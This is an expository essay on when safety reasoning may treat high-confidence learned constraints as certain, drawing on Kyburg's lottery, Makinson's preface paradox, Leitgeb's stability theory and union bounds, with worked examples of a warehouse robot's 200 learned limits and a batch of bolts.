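# Treating high-confidence learned constraints as certain facts in safety reasoning

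## What does it mean to treat a learned constraint as certain?

In engineering and computer science, a constraint is a limit on what a system may do, such as a top speed or a minimum distance from people. Engineers derive some constraints from physics or take them from regulations. They infer others, called learned constraints, from data, either because nobody knows how to write the limit down or because calculating it exactly would take too long. A learned constraint can be wrong because the data may be scarce, noisy or unlike the conditions of use, so it should be stated with a probability.

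Much safety reasoning stops tracking the probability that a learned constraint is wrong. An engineer establishes with 99.9% confidence that a limit holds and enters it in a planning program or a safety argument, and from then on everyone treats it as a fact. We call this step promotion. Philosophers ask a closely related question about when a person may accept a claim that is only very probable. Aviation and nuclear engineers face the same issue whenever they decide which small chances of failure an analysis may leave out.

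### Learned limits, hard limits and chances

For example, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, look for the cheapest food basket of 25 commodities that covers 12 nutrients and that recipients will find acceptable. The nutritional requirements are known, but no formula exists for palatability, so a model trained on earlier baskets predicts it, and the optimizer must keep the prediction above a threshold. The optimizer can guarantee that the *predicted* score clears the threshold, but not that the real basket's palatability does. Ovalle and colleagues call this second property ground-truth feasibility.

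Constraints can also be learned from watching experts. Recording good drivers is far easier than writing down everything they avoid, and Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use such recordings to infer the limits that the experts must have respected. But often infinitely many constraints would explain the same demonstration, as Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*. If a teacher never guides a robot arm towards the top shelf, the shelf may be off limits, or the teacher may have had no use for it that day.

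Once engineers have a limit, they must choose how strictly a plan has to follow it. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of strictness. Let c be a number that is positive when the robot violates the limit and zero or less otherwise.

- A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every moment, in every case that the model allows.
- A chance constraint requires Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p, for some stated probability p.
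- A soft constraint merely attaches a penalty to violations, so that a plan may break the limit at a price.

Brunke and colleagues note that the chance constraint becomes the hard one when p rises to 1. A standard example of a hard constraint is a minimum distance, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) writes as distance(s) ≥ d, where s is the robot's current state and d is the safety margin. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard constraints suit situations in which a single violation would be catastrophic, but they need accurate models. Chance constraints are less strict, and in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) present a training method that can require a robot to stay in its safe region for an entire run with at least a chosen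 probability. They used the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that the experiments did not meet all the assumptions of their theory.

An outsider can't tell from any of these labels whether anyone has promoted the limit. A chance constraint commonly deals with uncertainty about the robot's motion, such as whether a gust of wind or a slipping wheel may carry it past the limit, whereas promotion concerns uncertainty about where the limit is. A planner can keep the risk of collision below 1% while still treating the safe distance as certain. Chou and colleagues avoid promotion by including uncertainty about the limit in the chance constraint. Their planner keeps a probability distribution over the possible constraints and searches for a route that is safe with a stated probability under that distribution.

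### Treating a claim as true

Philosophers use the term "credence" for a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The doubt is one minus that probability. Full belief, by contrast, is all or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* contrasts simply believing that Vienna is the capital of Austria with believing one thing more strongly than another.

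Treating a claim as certain leads to different reasoning than treating it as very likely. Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* gives the example of someone choosing what to take to a vegan brunch. If she takes it for granted that the cookies contain no animal products, she can just pack them. If she only thinks this is very likely, she still has to consider that they might contain butter, and she may well bring something else.

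*Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder, 2011) gives the definition that best fits promotion. It says that a person treats a claim as true when she evaluates her options by the same procedure she would use if she supposed the claim were true. This definition applies fairly easily to a planning program. If the program would score every route in exactly the same way after someone proved the limit correct, it already treats the limit as true.

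In their example, Renzo has twenty minutes to return a rented DVD to a store on Canal Street. The express costs $3 and will get him there in time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop. If it does, he also pays a $5 fine. He reasons as follows.

| | Broadway train stops at Canal St. | Broadway train does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Take the Broadway train | out $2 | out $7 |
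| Take the express | out $3 | out $3 |

The Broadway train costs $4.50 on average and the express $3, so Renzo takes the express. He has accounted for one uncertainty but treated everything else in the table as certain, even though he could be wrong about any cell. The fare may have gone up, the Broadway train may stop at Canal Street and still arrive too late, or somebody may mug him on the way.

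Ross and Schroeder then add another possibility for him to track, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the scanner rejects his ticket and he has to buy another. The table grows from two columns to four, and the averages become $4.5002 and $3.0003, but he still takes the same train. He *acts* as if the scanner will accept the ticket in both versions, but he *treats it as true* only in the first, because there his calculation leaves out the other possibility. This distinction matters for machines because a robot whose planner tracks uncertainty and one whose planner has none to track may drive identically for years, and an observer would have to inspect the calculation to tell them apart.

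### Why nobody can avoid the step

Each additional yes-or-no doubt doubles the number of columns. If Renzo added ten doubts to the question of whether the train stops, he would have 2,048 columns, and the store would close before he could work through them.

The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), whose version of decision theory defines a problem by this sort of table, recognized the difficulty. He imagined a man named Jones deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep it. The convertible is worth having only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and illness in the family could make him regret buying either car, so the options only appear to be sure enjoyments. Savage concluded that in ordinary decisions, acts whose consequences are really uncertain must "play the role of sure consequences". Otherwise people would have to consider every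 contingency before every choice, which he thought beyond human power even for planning a picnic. Instead, they reason about what he called small worlds, situations simplified enough to make the calculations possible. He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice came down to judgment and experience, which leaves a safety engineer without a rule for deciding which uncertainties to ignore.

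Ross and Schroeder argue that people cannot always check whether the simplification is harmless, because the check is itself reasoning. If it takes uncertain claims for granted, it needs a check of its own, and if it takes nothing for granted, it is as impossible as the reasoning the simplification was meant to avoid. They conclude that people must have automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain claims as true, and that high stakes should be able to override those dispositions.

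This argument is strongest for a man on a station platform and much weaker as an excuse for a design team. Staffel distinguishes belief, which forms automatically, from acceptance, which is deciding to treat a claim as true while knowing that it may be false. Entering a learned limit in a planner is much closer to acceptance, because the team has months to think about it and somebody signs the document.

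Staffel also gives a small example of what is lost when you treat something very likely as certain. You want to know how likely rain is at a tennis match, but you have forgotten where the match is. Your credences are 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles, and the probabilities of rain there are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. The full calculation gives 0.772. If you rule out Los Angeles and split the remaining probability equally, you get 0.8 with less work. The error is small, but a friend who hears only the 0.8 can't tell that you left out a 4% possibility, or correct for it.

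Whether treating a likely claim as certain saves effort is disputed. If you rule out Los Angeles, you have to raise each of the other two credences from 0.48 to 0.5, and Staffel argues that such adjustments are generally too demanding for people. The shortcuts people can manage may leave their credences and beliefs in conflict. Kinney (2025) responds in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* with a model in which the adjustment is tractable, provided that people hold outright beliefs about which claims influence which. Promotion can then simplify reasoning, but only if the reasoner also takes these beliefs for granted.

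### Too loose and too tight

A learned constraint can be too loose or too tight. Suppose a robot can safely take a certain corner at up to 1.2 metres per second. A learned limit of 1.5 would allow unsafe speeds, while a limit of 0.8 would rule out some safe ones.

Methods that offer a guarantee usually guarantee only that the learned constraint is not too loose. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues let the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and return a constraint that is, with at least that confidence, no less restrictive than the true one. In their example of a car changing lanes, the quantity to estimate is the share of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. The method uses a figure low enough that the true share is at least as high with 90% confidence. When there are few demonstrations, this figure is very low, and the constraint is so severe that the car can do little.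 More data allow a looser constraint at the same confidence level. The method therefore includes a separate test of whether there are enough data for a policy that is both safe enough and useful enough.

An overly tight constraint can stop a robot from working at all, or even make it unsafe. Chou and colleagues observe that if a robot must satisfy every constraint consistent with its demonstrations, it may have no permissible route in most realistic settings, such as a cluttered home. A robot that stops because it has no route can also cause harm, for example by blocking a fire exit. The same limit can also be too tight in some conditions and too loose in others. A single speed cap learned from a mixture of dry and wet floors may be needlessly low for the dry floors and too high for the wet ones.

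### A robot with 200 facts

A warehouse robot, for example, carries goods among shelves and people. From test drives and sensor records, its designers have learned 200 limits on how fast it may go in each part of the building, how close it may come to shelves and people, and how much it may carry at what height. Each limit has a 99.9% probability of being correct, meaning that it neither permits harm nor blocks a harmless movement the work requires. The planner receives all 200 as hard constraints. It discards any route that breaks one of them and allows all others, without using the 99.9% probability in its calculations.

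That figure describes the limit, and it is easy to misread as a failure rate. A limit with a doubt of 0.001 is not one that lets the robot down on every thousandth trip. Most probably it is correct and stays correct for as long as conditions do. If it is wrong, it is wrong on every trip that depends on it. (Statistical certificates keep the two ideas apart with two symbols, ε for how often a certified system breaks its limit and δ for the chance that the certificate is false.)

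The designers can reasonably defend treating the limits as certain, because they have to simplify somehow. Storing 200 probabilities is easy, but planning for every combination of right and wrong limits would mean considering 2²⁰⁰ cases, roughly a 1 followed by 60 zeros. For any one limit, the simplification ignores only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the limit is wrong.

But treating the limits as certain discards the 200 doubts, which are needed to estimate the total risk. Even the crudest method, the union bound, which caps the chance of at least one error at the sum of the separate chances, requires them as inputs. The planner also now reasons deductively, and in deduction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "there is no loss of confidence as derivations get longer". The planner therefore rates a route whose safety depends on 150 of the limits exactly as safe as one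 that depends on three. The list also doesn't distinguish a limit that protects the corner of a pallet from one that protects somebody's legs.

The warehouse planner also can't learn from experience that its limit is wrong. Under the ordinary rule for revising probabilities, a claim with probability 1 keeps probability 1 whatever the evidence. If the robot scrapes the same shelf every morning, a planner like the one Chou and colleagues built can shift its probabilities towards a tighter limit, but the warehouse planner has no probability to shift. Renzo could have stopped taking the timetable for granted if he had noticed a sign announcing delays. The robot will go on using its limit until a person thinks to reopen the question, and nothing in the list of 200 facts indicates where that person should look.

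When is it sound to treat a learned constraint as certain, given what depends on its being right? And how much total risk arises from doing this for 200 limits, over thousands of trips and with each new version of the software?

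## Why is high probability alone not a safe rule for acceptance?

The simplest policy for promoting learned constraints is the threshold rule, which treats one as true once its probability passes a chosen number, say 99%. Philosophers know this rule as the Lockean thesis, a name Richard Foley gave it in the early 1990s because of some remarks in John Locke's *Essay*. Foley held that to believe something is just to be confident enough of it. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* reports little agreement on how confident is enough, except that the figure lies between 0.5 and 1.

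A safety team follows this rule if it accepts any limit with a probability above 99%. The rule is reasonable for a single limit, which is almost certainly correct, but it causes problems when the team reasons from several accepted limits at once.

### Kyburg's lottery

Henry Kyburg presented the problem to a meeting of logicians in 1959 and published it in 1961. His 1970 version, quoted in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012), uses a million tickets, but a thousand are enough. Suppose that exactly one ticket in a fair lottery of 1,000 will win, and that you accept any claim with a probability above 0.99.

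1. Ticket 1 has a 0.001 chance of winning, so the claim that it will lose has a probability of 0.999. You may accept that ticket 1 will lose.
2. The same goes for ticket 2, ticket 3 and every other ticket, so you may accept 1,000 claims of this kind.
3. By conjunction closure, whoever may accept each of several claims may accept all of them together. You may therefore accept that all 1,000 tickets will lose.
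4. You also know that one ticket will win. You now accept a contradiction.

The probability that the first *k* tickets all lose is 1 − *k*/1000. For ten tickets it is 0.99, which already fails the threshold, for 500 it is 0.5, and for all 1,000 it is zero. Someone who keeps applying conjunction closure therefore accepts longer and longer conjunctions even as their probability falls to zero.

A larger lottery defeats any stricter threshold below 1. If the threshold is *t*, choose a number of tickets *n* greater than 1/(1 − *t*). Each ticket then loses with probability 1 − 1/*n*, which is more than *t*, and the four steps still apply. A threshold of 0.99 fails with 101 tickets, and a threshold of 0.9999 fails with 10,001. If a team tolerates only a one-in-a-billion doubt about each claim, a billion and one tickets are enough. Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, describes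 the result as a conflict between the threshold rule and two principles that seem just as hard to contest, conjunction closure and a ban on contradictions. Few people want to allow contradictions, so most of the debate has been about the threshold rule and conjunction closure.

### One cracked bolt in a thousand

The lottery problem can also arise in engineering. Suppose a supplier delivers 1,000 bolts and then reports that exactly one has a hidden crack, but nobody knows which. The factory accepts any bolt with at least a 99.9% probability of being sound, and every bolt in the batch meets that standard.

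If the factory builds a crane that uses all 1,000 bolts, its records will list every bolt as accepted, but the crane is certain to contain the cracked one. A smaller crane that uses 200 bolts picked at random has a 20% chance of containing it, and a customer who buys a single spare has a 0.1% chance of getting it. The inspector treated each bolt the same way in all three cases, but the risk depends on how many bolts someone relies on at once, which the acceptance procedure doesn't take into account.

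The warehouse robot's 200 limits differ from the bolts in that nobody knows that any of the limits is wrong. The robot's designers are more like the writer in Makinson's preface paradox, who believes every sentence in a book but expects a mistake somewhere. A rule for acceptance should also work for the bolts, which are the harder case.

### Giving up conjunction closure

Kyburg kept the threshold rule and gave up conjunction closure. In his view, you may believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose without being entitled to believe that they all will. Foley took the same position. Silva gives a simple reason for its appeal. Twelve independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each have only about a 0.28 probability of all being true, so a person who accepts the twelve and then conjoins them believes something much more likely to be false than true.

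Giving up conjunction closure may matter little to someone with a collection of unrelated opinions, but it is a serious problem for a planner. A route that passes a shelf, rounds a corner and crosses a walkway is safe only if the limits for all three places hold, so "this route is safe" is itself a conjunction. Without conjunction closure, accepting each limit doesn't entitle a team to accept the route as safe. The planner still combines the limits, even if its designers follow Kyburg in rejecting closure.

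Makinson proposes a compromise that keeps conjunction but treats it as a "lossy" rule, like compressing a photograph. By the union bound, two limits that each hold with probability 0.999 both hold with probability at least 0.998. A person may therefore conjoin claims in moderation if their probabilities start well above the required level and she keeps track of the loss. This seems to be the right advice for a safety team, provided that it has kept the probability of error for each limit.

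Makinson also discusses promotion itself, which he calls "quick and dirty" reasoning, in which the reasoner treats an accepted claim as certain until something forces them to drop it. He thinks this is foolhardy where better numbers are available. Promotion lets the reasoner conjoin accepted claims, but it is more dangerous that it also lets them add new facts without rechecking those claims. This is safe if a claim really is certain, because it stays certain whatever facts are added. If the claim is merely probable, one new fact can reduce its probability to zero, whereas the doubt about a conjunction of two claims is at most the sum of their separate doubts. For example, a speed limit that is 99.9% likely to be right for a floor picked at random may be certainly wrong for a floor that the cleaners have just waxed.

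Another option is to tolerate the contradiction, which Makinson would do when it takes a very large number of beliefs to produce it and removing it would be too burdensome. The bolts meet the first condition, since the contradiction requires all 1,000 acceptances plus the supplier's phone call. They probably don't meet the second, because scanning 1,000 bolts is tedious but a small burden compared with a crane collapse.

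### Accepting only what is certain

Other philosophers reject the threshold rule and hold that no probability below 1 is enough for belief. On this view, you should believe that your lottery ticket will very probably lose, but not that it will lose. Many people's reactions to lotteries support this view. Staffel (2015) remarks in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries* that someone who really believed her ticket would lose would have no reason to keep it.

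Staffel attributes these reactions to the kind of evidence involved. If your ticket were the winner, you would still have the same evidence you have now. Suppose instead you read in the newspaper that another ticket won. If yours had won, the newspaper would most likely have reported that, so the report bears on your ticket in a way that the size of the lottery does not.

The philosopher Lara Buchak makes a similar point with an example in which a bus hits a car at night. In one version, the blue bus company runs 90% of the buses in town. In the other, the blue and red companies each run half, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports that the bus was blue. The probability that a blue bus hit the car is 0.9 in both versions. Buchak argues that it is rational to believe this outright only in the version with the witness, and courts have likewise refused to convict on statistics alone.

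The cracked bolt fits this analysis. Nobody has inspected any of the bolts, and the 99.9% comes only from the size of the batch. An ultrasound scan would be evidence like the witness's, because a cracked bolt would probably have failed it. But the analysis would count against many learned constraints. A limit based on how often test drives ended without an accident seems much like the 90% share of buses, and Silva notes that philosophers still dispute whether such evidence is always too weak for belief or only sometimes. It is also unclear how much the distinction should matter to a safety team, since someone who always trusts a witness who is right 90% of the time will be wrong as often as someone who always trusts the 90% share.

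Kyburg replied that people who demand certainty would be left with almost no beliefs about the world. In engineering the consequence is at least as severe. No finite set of test drives makes a general limit certain, so no learned constraint would ever qualify. A team could still use its limits with the probabilities attached, as some motion planners do, but for 200 limits that brings back the 2²⁰⁰ combinations that made promotion attractive.

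### Why the repairs collapse

Many philosophers have looked for a rule between these positions. They propose that high probability justifies acceptance unless the claim has a special feature, called a defeater, which they try to define so that it excludes claims about lottery tickets but not ordinary claims. John Pollock, for example, proposed excluding any claim that belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of highly probable claims, meaning a set whose members can't all be true but would be consistent if you removed any one of them. "Ticket 1 will lose" belongs to such a set, together with the corresponding claims about the other tickets, but "The speed limit for this corner is correct" doesn't appear to.

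Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, show how a claim that is highly probable but not certain can belong to an inconsistent set of highly probable claims. Suppose the corner claim is such a claim and passes the threshold. Take a lottery that one ticket must win, large enough that each ticket's probability of losing also passes. For each ticket, form the claim "either the corner limit is wrong or this ticket will lose". Each of these claims is at least as probable as the ticket's losing, so each passes the threshold too. But if the corner limit is correct, they can all be true only if every ticket loses, which is impossible. The corner claim and the either-or claims therefore form an inconsistent set. Without the corner claim, the others could all be true, because the limit could be wrong, so the corner claim also belongs to a minimal inconsistent set.

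This argument applies to any claim with a probability between the threshold and 1, not just claims about corners, so Pollock's defeater excludes every uncertain claim. Douven and Williamson use the same construction against a proposal by Sharon Ryan and one by Douven himself.

Douven and Williamson show that no defeater can make a high-probability rule safe if the rule considers only the probabilities of claims and the logical relations between them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable possibilities and such a rule lets you accept a claim that is true in 999 of them. If you swap the excluded possibility with any other, you get a claim with the same probability and the same logical position, so the rule must accept that claim too. Making every possible swap gives you 1,000 acceptable claims, each excluding a different possibility, and their conjunction excludes all of them. The contradiction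 in Kyburg's lottery therefore arises in any finite set of equally probable possibilities, unless the rule accepts only claims with probability 1.

Slightly weakening conjunction closure does not help. If you may conjoin accepted claims only when the result is consistent, you can still conjoin the 1,000 claims one at a time and stop just before the contradiction. Only one possibility then remains, and you have accepted it even though you are 99.9% sure it is false.

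The theorem has limits, and Douven and Williamson are open about them. It assumes finitely many equally probable possibilities, and for infinite cases they obtain only approximations. It also doesn't cover rules that take account of what a claim is about or where the evidence came from. But it does dispose of a hope that a safety engineer might reasonably have had, that one could write an acceptance standard consisting of a number and some automatic consistency checks, and then conjoin whatever passed. For equally probable possibilities, no such standard exists short of certainty. (This outcome fits Williamson's own theory, in which whatever you know has probability 1 on your evidence. An engineer who adopted it would have to ask whether the team *knows* the limit, which is hardly an easier question.)

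### Leitgeb's stability theory

When some possibilities are much more probable than others, the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb can keep conjunction closure, the laws of probability and a version of the threshold rule all at once. He calls a claim stable if its probability stays above one half after you learn anything compatible with it. On his account, a rational person's strongest belief, the conjunction of everything she believes, must be stable, and she also believes whatever follows from it.

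When the list of possibilities is finite, a claim may be believed if each possibility in which it is true is more probable than all the possibilities in which it is false combined. This is because the most damaging thing you could learn without refuting the claim would rule out all but one of the possibilities in which it is true and none of those in which it is false. If the one that remains has probability *p* and those in which the claim is false have total probability *q*, the claim now has probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), which is above one half exactly when *p* is greater than *q*.

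Suppose a robot has stopped in an aisle. A technician thinks the cause is a flat battery (probability 0.5), a jammed wheel (0.3), a faulty sensor (0.15) or a software crash (0.05).

| Claim about the cause | Probability | Least probable member | Everything outside | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Battery or sensor | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 | No |
| Battery or wheel | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
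| Battery, wheel or sensor | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Any of the four | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | Yes |

The technician may therefore believe that the fault is in the battery or the wheel. If she then finds that the battery is fine, the probability that the fault is in the wheel is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, and she can keep her belief. Her beliefs are also exactly the claims with a probability of at least 0.8, because every claim that follows from "battery or wheel" reaches 0.8 and no other claim exceeds 0.7. She can therefore conjoin any number of her beliefs, and the probability of the result will never fall below the threshold.

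She could also be more cautious and believe only that it is the battery, the wheel or the sensor, which sets the threshold at 0.95. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, distinguishes two versions of the theory. The strict version requires her to adopt the strongest stable claim, while Leitgeb's later version lets her choose among the stable claims. The stakes can influence that choice.

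The test gives a very different result in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets. If a set leaves out at least one ticket, each ticket in it has a probability of 0.001, and the tickets outside it have a combined probability of at least 0.001. No ticket in the set is therefore more probable than those outside combined, so only the complete set passes. You may believe only that some ticket will win, and the factory may believe only that one of its bolts is cracked. Douven and Williamson's theorem would lead us to expect this, since the tickets are equally probable.

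In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) reach the same condition from the other direction, by asking when the claims above a probability threshold already include everything that follows from them. They prove that this happens exactly when the collection has a strongest claim and each possibility in that claim is more probable than all the possibilities outside it combined. So a strongest claim that leaves *n* possibilities open must have a probability greater than *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 2/3 for two possibilities and just over 0.999 for 1,000.

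### The robot's 200 limits

We can apply the test to the warehouse robot's 200 limits, each with a doubt of 0.001, if we assume that their errors are independent. (Errors in real limits that come from the same sensors probably aren't.) The possibilities are then the 2²⁰⁰ combinations of right and wrong limits.

The probability that all 200 limits hold is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.819, which leaves about 0.181 for all other possibilities combined. The claim that all 200 hold therefore passes the test easily, and the designers may believe it along with each individual limit. Their beliefs are consistent, and they may also believe any conjunction of them, so no lottery paradox can arise.

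The limits also have an 18% chance of being wrong. That is alarming for the designers of a robot that works around people, and stability at level one half does not rule it out. Leitgeb's theory protects a believer from contradicting herself and from losing a belief too easily when she learns something new, but it does not protect her from error. A team could satisfy his test with nearly a 50% chance that at least one of its limits is wrong.

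The designers also cannot fall back on a slightly weaker belief. "At most one limit is wrong" has a probability of 98.3%, but it leaves 201 possibilities open and so would need a probability above 201/202, or about 99.5%. If the designers count every combination separately, the next stable claim below "all 200 hold" is "at least two of them hold", so they have to accept either all the limits or practically nothing.

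With more limits, even the first option disappears. The probability that all the limits hold is 0.5004 for 692 limits and 0.4999 for 693. A team with 692 limits may accept every one. If it adds one more equally well-tested limit, the strongest stable claim drops to "at least two of the 693 hold", and the team may no longer accept any particular limit. It seems unlikely that the addition changed the evidence for the other 692 that much.

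Mierzewski defines stability for any level from one half upwards, so the designers could raise the level. At 0.99, each possibility in the set must be more than 99 times as probable as everything outside the set. "All the limits hold" then meets the standard for up to ten limits. That seems a much more sensible standard for safety, but for this claim it amounts to requiring that the whole conjunction have a probability above 0.99. The designers would have to calculate the joint probability of their limits, and it is not obvious what they would then gain from the rest of the theory.

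### Objections to stability

Staffel argues that the theory handles fair lotteries well only because they are fair. In a lottery with six tickets whose chances of winning are 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, the first two tickets form a stable set, since 0.3 is more than the other four tickets' combined chance of 0.2. The owner of the third ticket may therefore believe that it will lose, although it has an 11% chance of winning. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, nobody may believe that any particular ticket will lose. If the trouble with lotteries is that the evidence is purely statistical, as many people think, then the theory forbids belief in the wrong cases.

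The theory also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. An inspector who asks only whether bolt 1 or some other bolt is cracked has two possibilities, with probabilities 0.001 and 0.999, and may believe that bolt 1 is sound. If a thousand inspectors each ask this about their own bolt, they may all sign off on their bolts, and the contradiction returns when someone combines their reports. Leitgeb can reply that counting every ticket or bolt separately is more natural, but factories often naturally divide the work by assigning one bolt to each inspector.

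Dividing possibilities more finely can also make the test fail. Staffel describes someone who may believe a claim with a probability of 0.76, made up of two possibilities at 0.44 and 0.32, with 0.24 outside. She then starts to wonder about an unrelated coin toss, which splits each possibility in two. The smaller possibility inside the set becomes two at 0.16 each, while the total outside is still 0.24. The test now fails, so she has to give up her belief. The philosophers Branden Fitelson and Gerhard Schurz independently found the same problem.

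The robot's designers face the same problem. Suppose they also consider which of the five working days the next delivery will arrive on, and think each equally likely. "All 200 limits hold" is now divided into five possibilities, each with a probability of 0.164, which is lower than the 0.181 probability that at least one limit fails. The claim therefore fails the stability test, and again they may not accept any single limit. The sensible response is to leave delivery days out of the analysis, but then somebody has to decide which distinctions matter. Savage, writing about small worlds, could not reduce this judgement to criteria. Staffel concludes that if the result depends this much on context, it is doubtful how much the stability test contributes.

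The strict version of the theory does have a real advantage over the warehouse planner, which has no probabilities left to update. The believer keeps her probabilities and works out her beliefs from them again when she learns something. According to Mierzewski, the theory is unusual in that revising the beliefs directly gives the same result as updating the probabilities and then applying the rule.

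Mierzewski also shows that reasoning by cases mostly fails for beliefs of this kind. Suppose that the floor is equally likely to be wet or dry, and that a speed limit has a 60% chance of being correct in either case. If the robot's controller knows whether the floor is wet or dry, the limit passes the test at level one half, by 0.6 to 0.4. If it doesn't know, the limit fails, because the two possibilities in which the limit is correct (wet floor and dry floor) have a probability of only 0.3 each, less than the 0.4 probability that the limit is wrong. A controller that followed the rule would accept the limit after checking the floor, whatever it found, but not before.

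## How fast do small doubts add up across many accepted claims?

The chance that at least one of the robot's 200 limits is wrong is 18% if errors in different limits are independent. The designers don't know whether the errors are independent, so they need to know how high the chance could be if they aren't. The closest philosophical puzzle to their position is the preface paradox.

### An author who expects a mistake

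Academic writers usually take responsibility for any errors that remain in their books, and some say outright that errors remain. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) quotes the mathematician R. L. Wilder, who thanked his colleagues and students and added that "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein are not their fault". Wilder presumably believed each statement in his book, or he would have changed it. He also had good reason to believe his preface, because readers find mistakes even in careful books. But if he believed every statement in the book and also believed that at least one was false, his beliefs couldn't all be true.

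Makinson's tentative answer was that we can call a single belief rational, or a whole set of beliefs, and that these are different judgements. Each of the author's beliefs is rational, including the one in the preface, but the set is not. He admitted that this might be unwelcome, since the author would have to change his beliefs to make the set rational. It is hard to see what he should change. He has no idea which statement is false, and striking out the preface would only make the book less honest. (As we saw, Makinson later allowed some large inconsistent sets to stand.)

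Kyburg's lottery leads to a similar contradiction, but there the claims are that each of 1,000 tickets will lose, and they cannot all be true because some ticket must win. A book's 1,000 statements could all be true, although this is improbable, and the author expects a mistake only because earlier books contained mistakes.

This difference determines whether checking some of the claims reduces the total doubt. Suppose an inspector scans 500 of the 1,000 bolts in the batch with one cracked bolt and finds them all sound. Each remaining bolt has a 1 in 500 chance of being the cracked one, up from 1 in 1,000, so the doubts about the unscanned bolts still sum to 100%. If she verifies half the statements in a book, the other half become no more suspect, and perhaps less, since she has learned that the author is careful, so the total doubt falls by about half. As far as anyone knows, the robot's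 limits are like the statements, so the designers reduce their total doubt with every limit they check.

### Adding up the doubts

The union bound is the simplest way to total the doubts. If A and B are two possible errors, then

Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B) ≤ Pr(A) + Pr(B).

We can then treat "A or B" as a single error, add a third error C in the same way, and repeat until every error is included.

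The sum counts twice the cases in which both errors occur, so it can be too high but never too low.

The same reasoning applies to conclusions deduced from the claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) presents a theorem of the philosopher Ernest Adams, which Patrick Suppes had already established in 1966. Under this theorem, the doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the union bound limits the chance of that. This limit can't be lowered without further information, because if the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the doubt about the conclusion exactly equal to the sum.

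The doubt in a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts in its premises, however many steps the derivation takes. A forty-page proof from three premises adds up at most three doubts, even if it uses one of those premises in fifty places. But a conclusion that draws on many uncertain premises can be very doubtful. A route whose safety depends on three of the robot's limits has a doubt of at most 0.3%, while one that depends on 150 has a doubt of at most 15%.

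The simple sum is sometimes needlessly high. Suppose the robot rounds a corner safely if its speed limit there is correct and at least one of two learned stopping distances is correct, one for its laser scanner and one for its camera. The doubt is 0.1% for the speed limit and 0.2% for each stopping distance. The designers' list also includes a load limit, which is irrelevant to the corner and has a doubt of 0.4%. Adding all four doubts gives 0.9%, while leaving out the load limit gives 0.5%.

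Adams also proved a refined version, which weights each premise by how essential it is. The argument fails without the speed limit, so the speed limit has a weight of 1. It also fails if both stopping distances are removed, but not if only one is, so each has a weight of one half. In general, a premise's weight is one divided by the size of the smallest group containing it such that the argument fails if the whole group is removed, but not if only some of it is. The load limit belongs to no such group, so its weight is zero. The bound is now 0.1% + 0.1% + 0.1%, or 0.3%, and it holds even if the scanner and the camera always fail together. If their errors were independent, the doubt would be barely above 0.1%, but the designers would first have to show that they are independent.

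### The robot's limits under three assumptions

Each of the 200 limits has a 0.001 chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong depends on how the errors are related.

| Relation between the errors | Chance of at least one wrong limit | Average number of wrong limits if any is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No two can occur together | 20% | 1 |
| Independent | 18.1% | 1.1 |
| All occur together | 0.1% | 200 |

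The 20% is the union bound, and the chance that at least one limit is wrong reaches it only if no two limits can be wrong at once. The bolts meet this condition because only one is cracked. The errors would all occur together only if a single fault lay behind every limit, such as a badly calibrated sensor on the robot that collected the data. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The designers can rely on the 20% figure without knowing how the errors are related, because the union bound doesn't assume independence. The 18.1% figure does, and the true probability would be higher if the errors tended to exclude one another. The union bound still requires that each doubt of 0.001 is not too low.

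When the total is small, the bound is only slightly higher than the chance of at least one error if errors are independent. For ten limits, the two figures are 1% and 0.996%. For 1,000 limits, they are 100% and 63%, and beyond that point the bound is not useful. The bound can also be far too high when errors share causes. If the 200 limits came from ten sensors, with 20 limits from each, and the limits from any one sensor were all right or all wrong together, the chance of at least one error would be only about 1%, compared with a bound of 20%.

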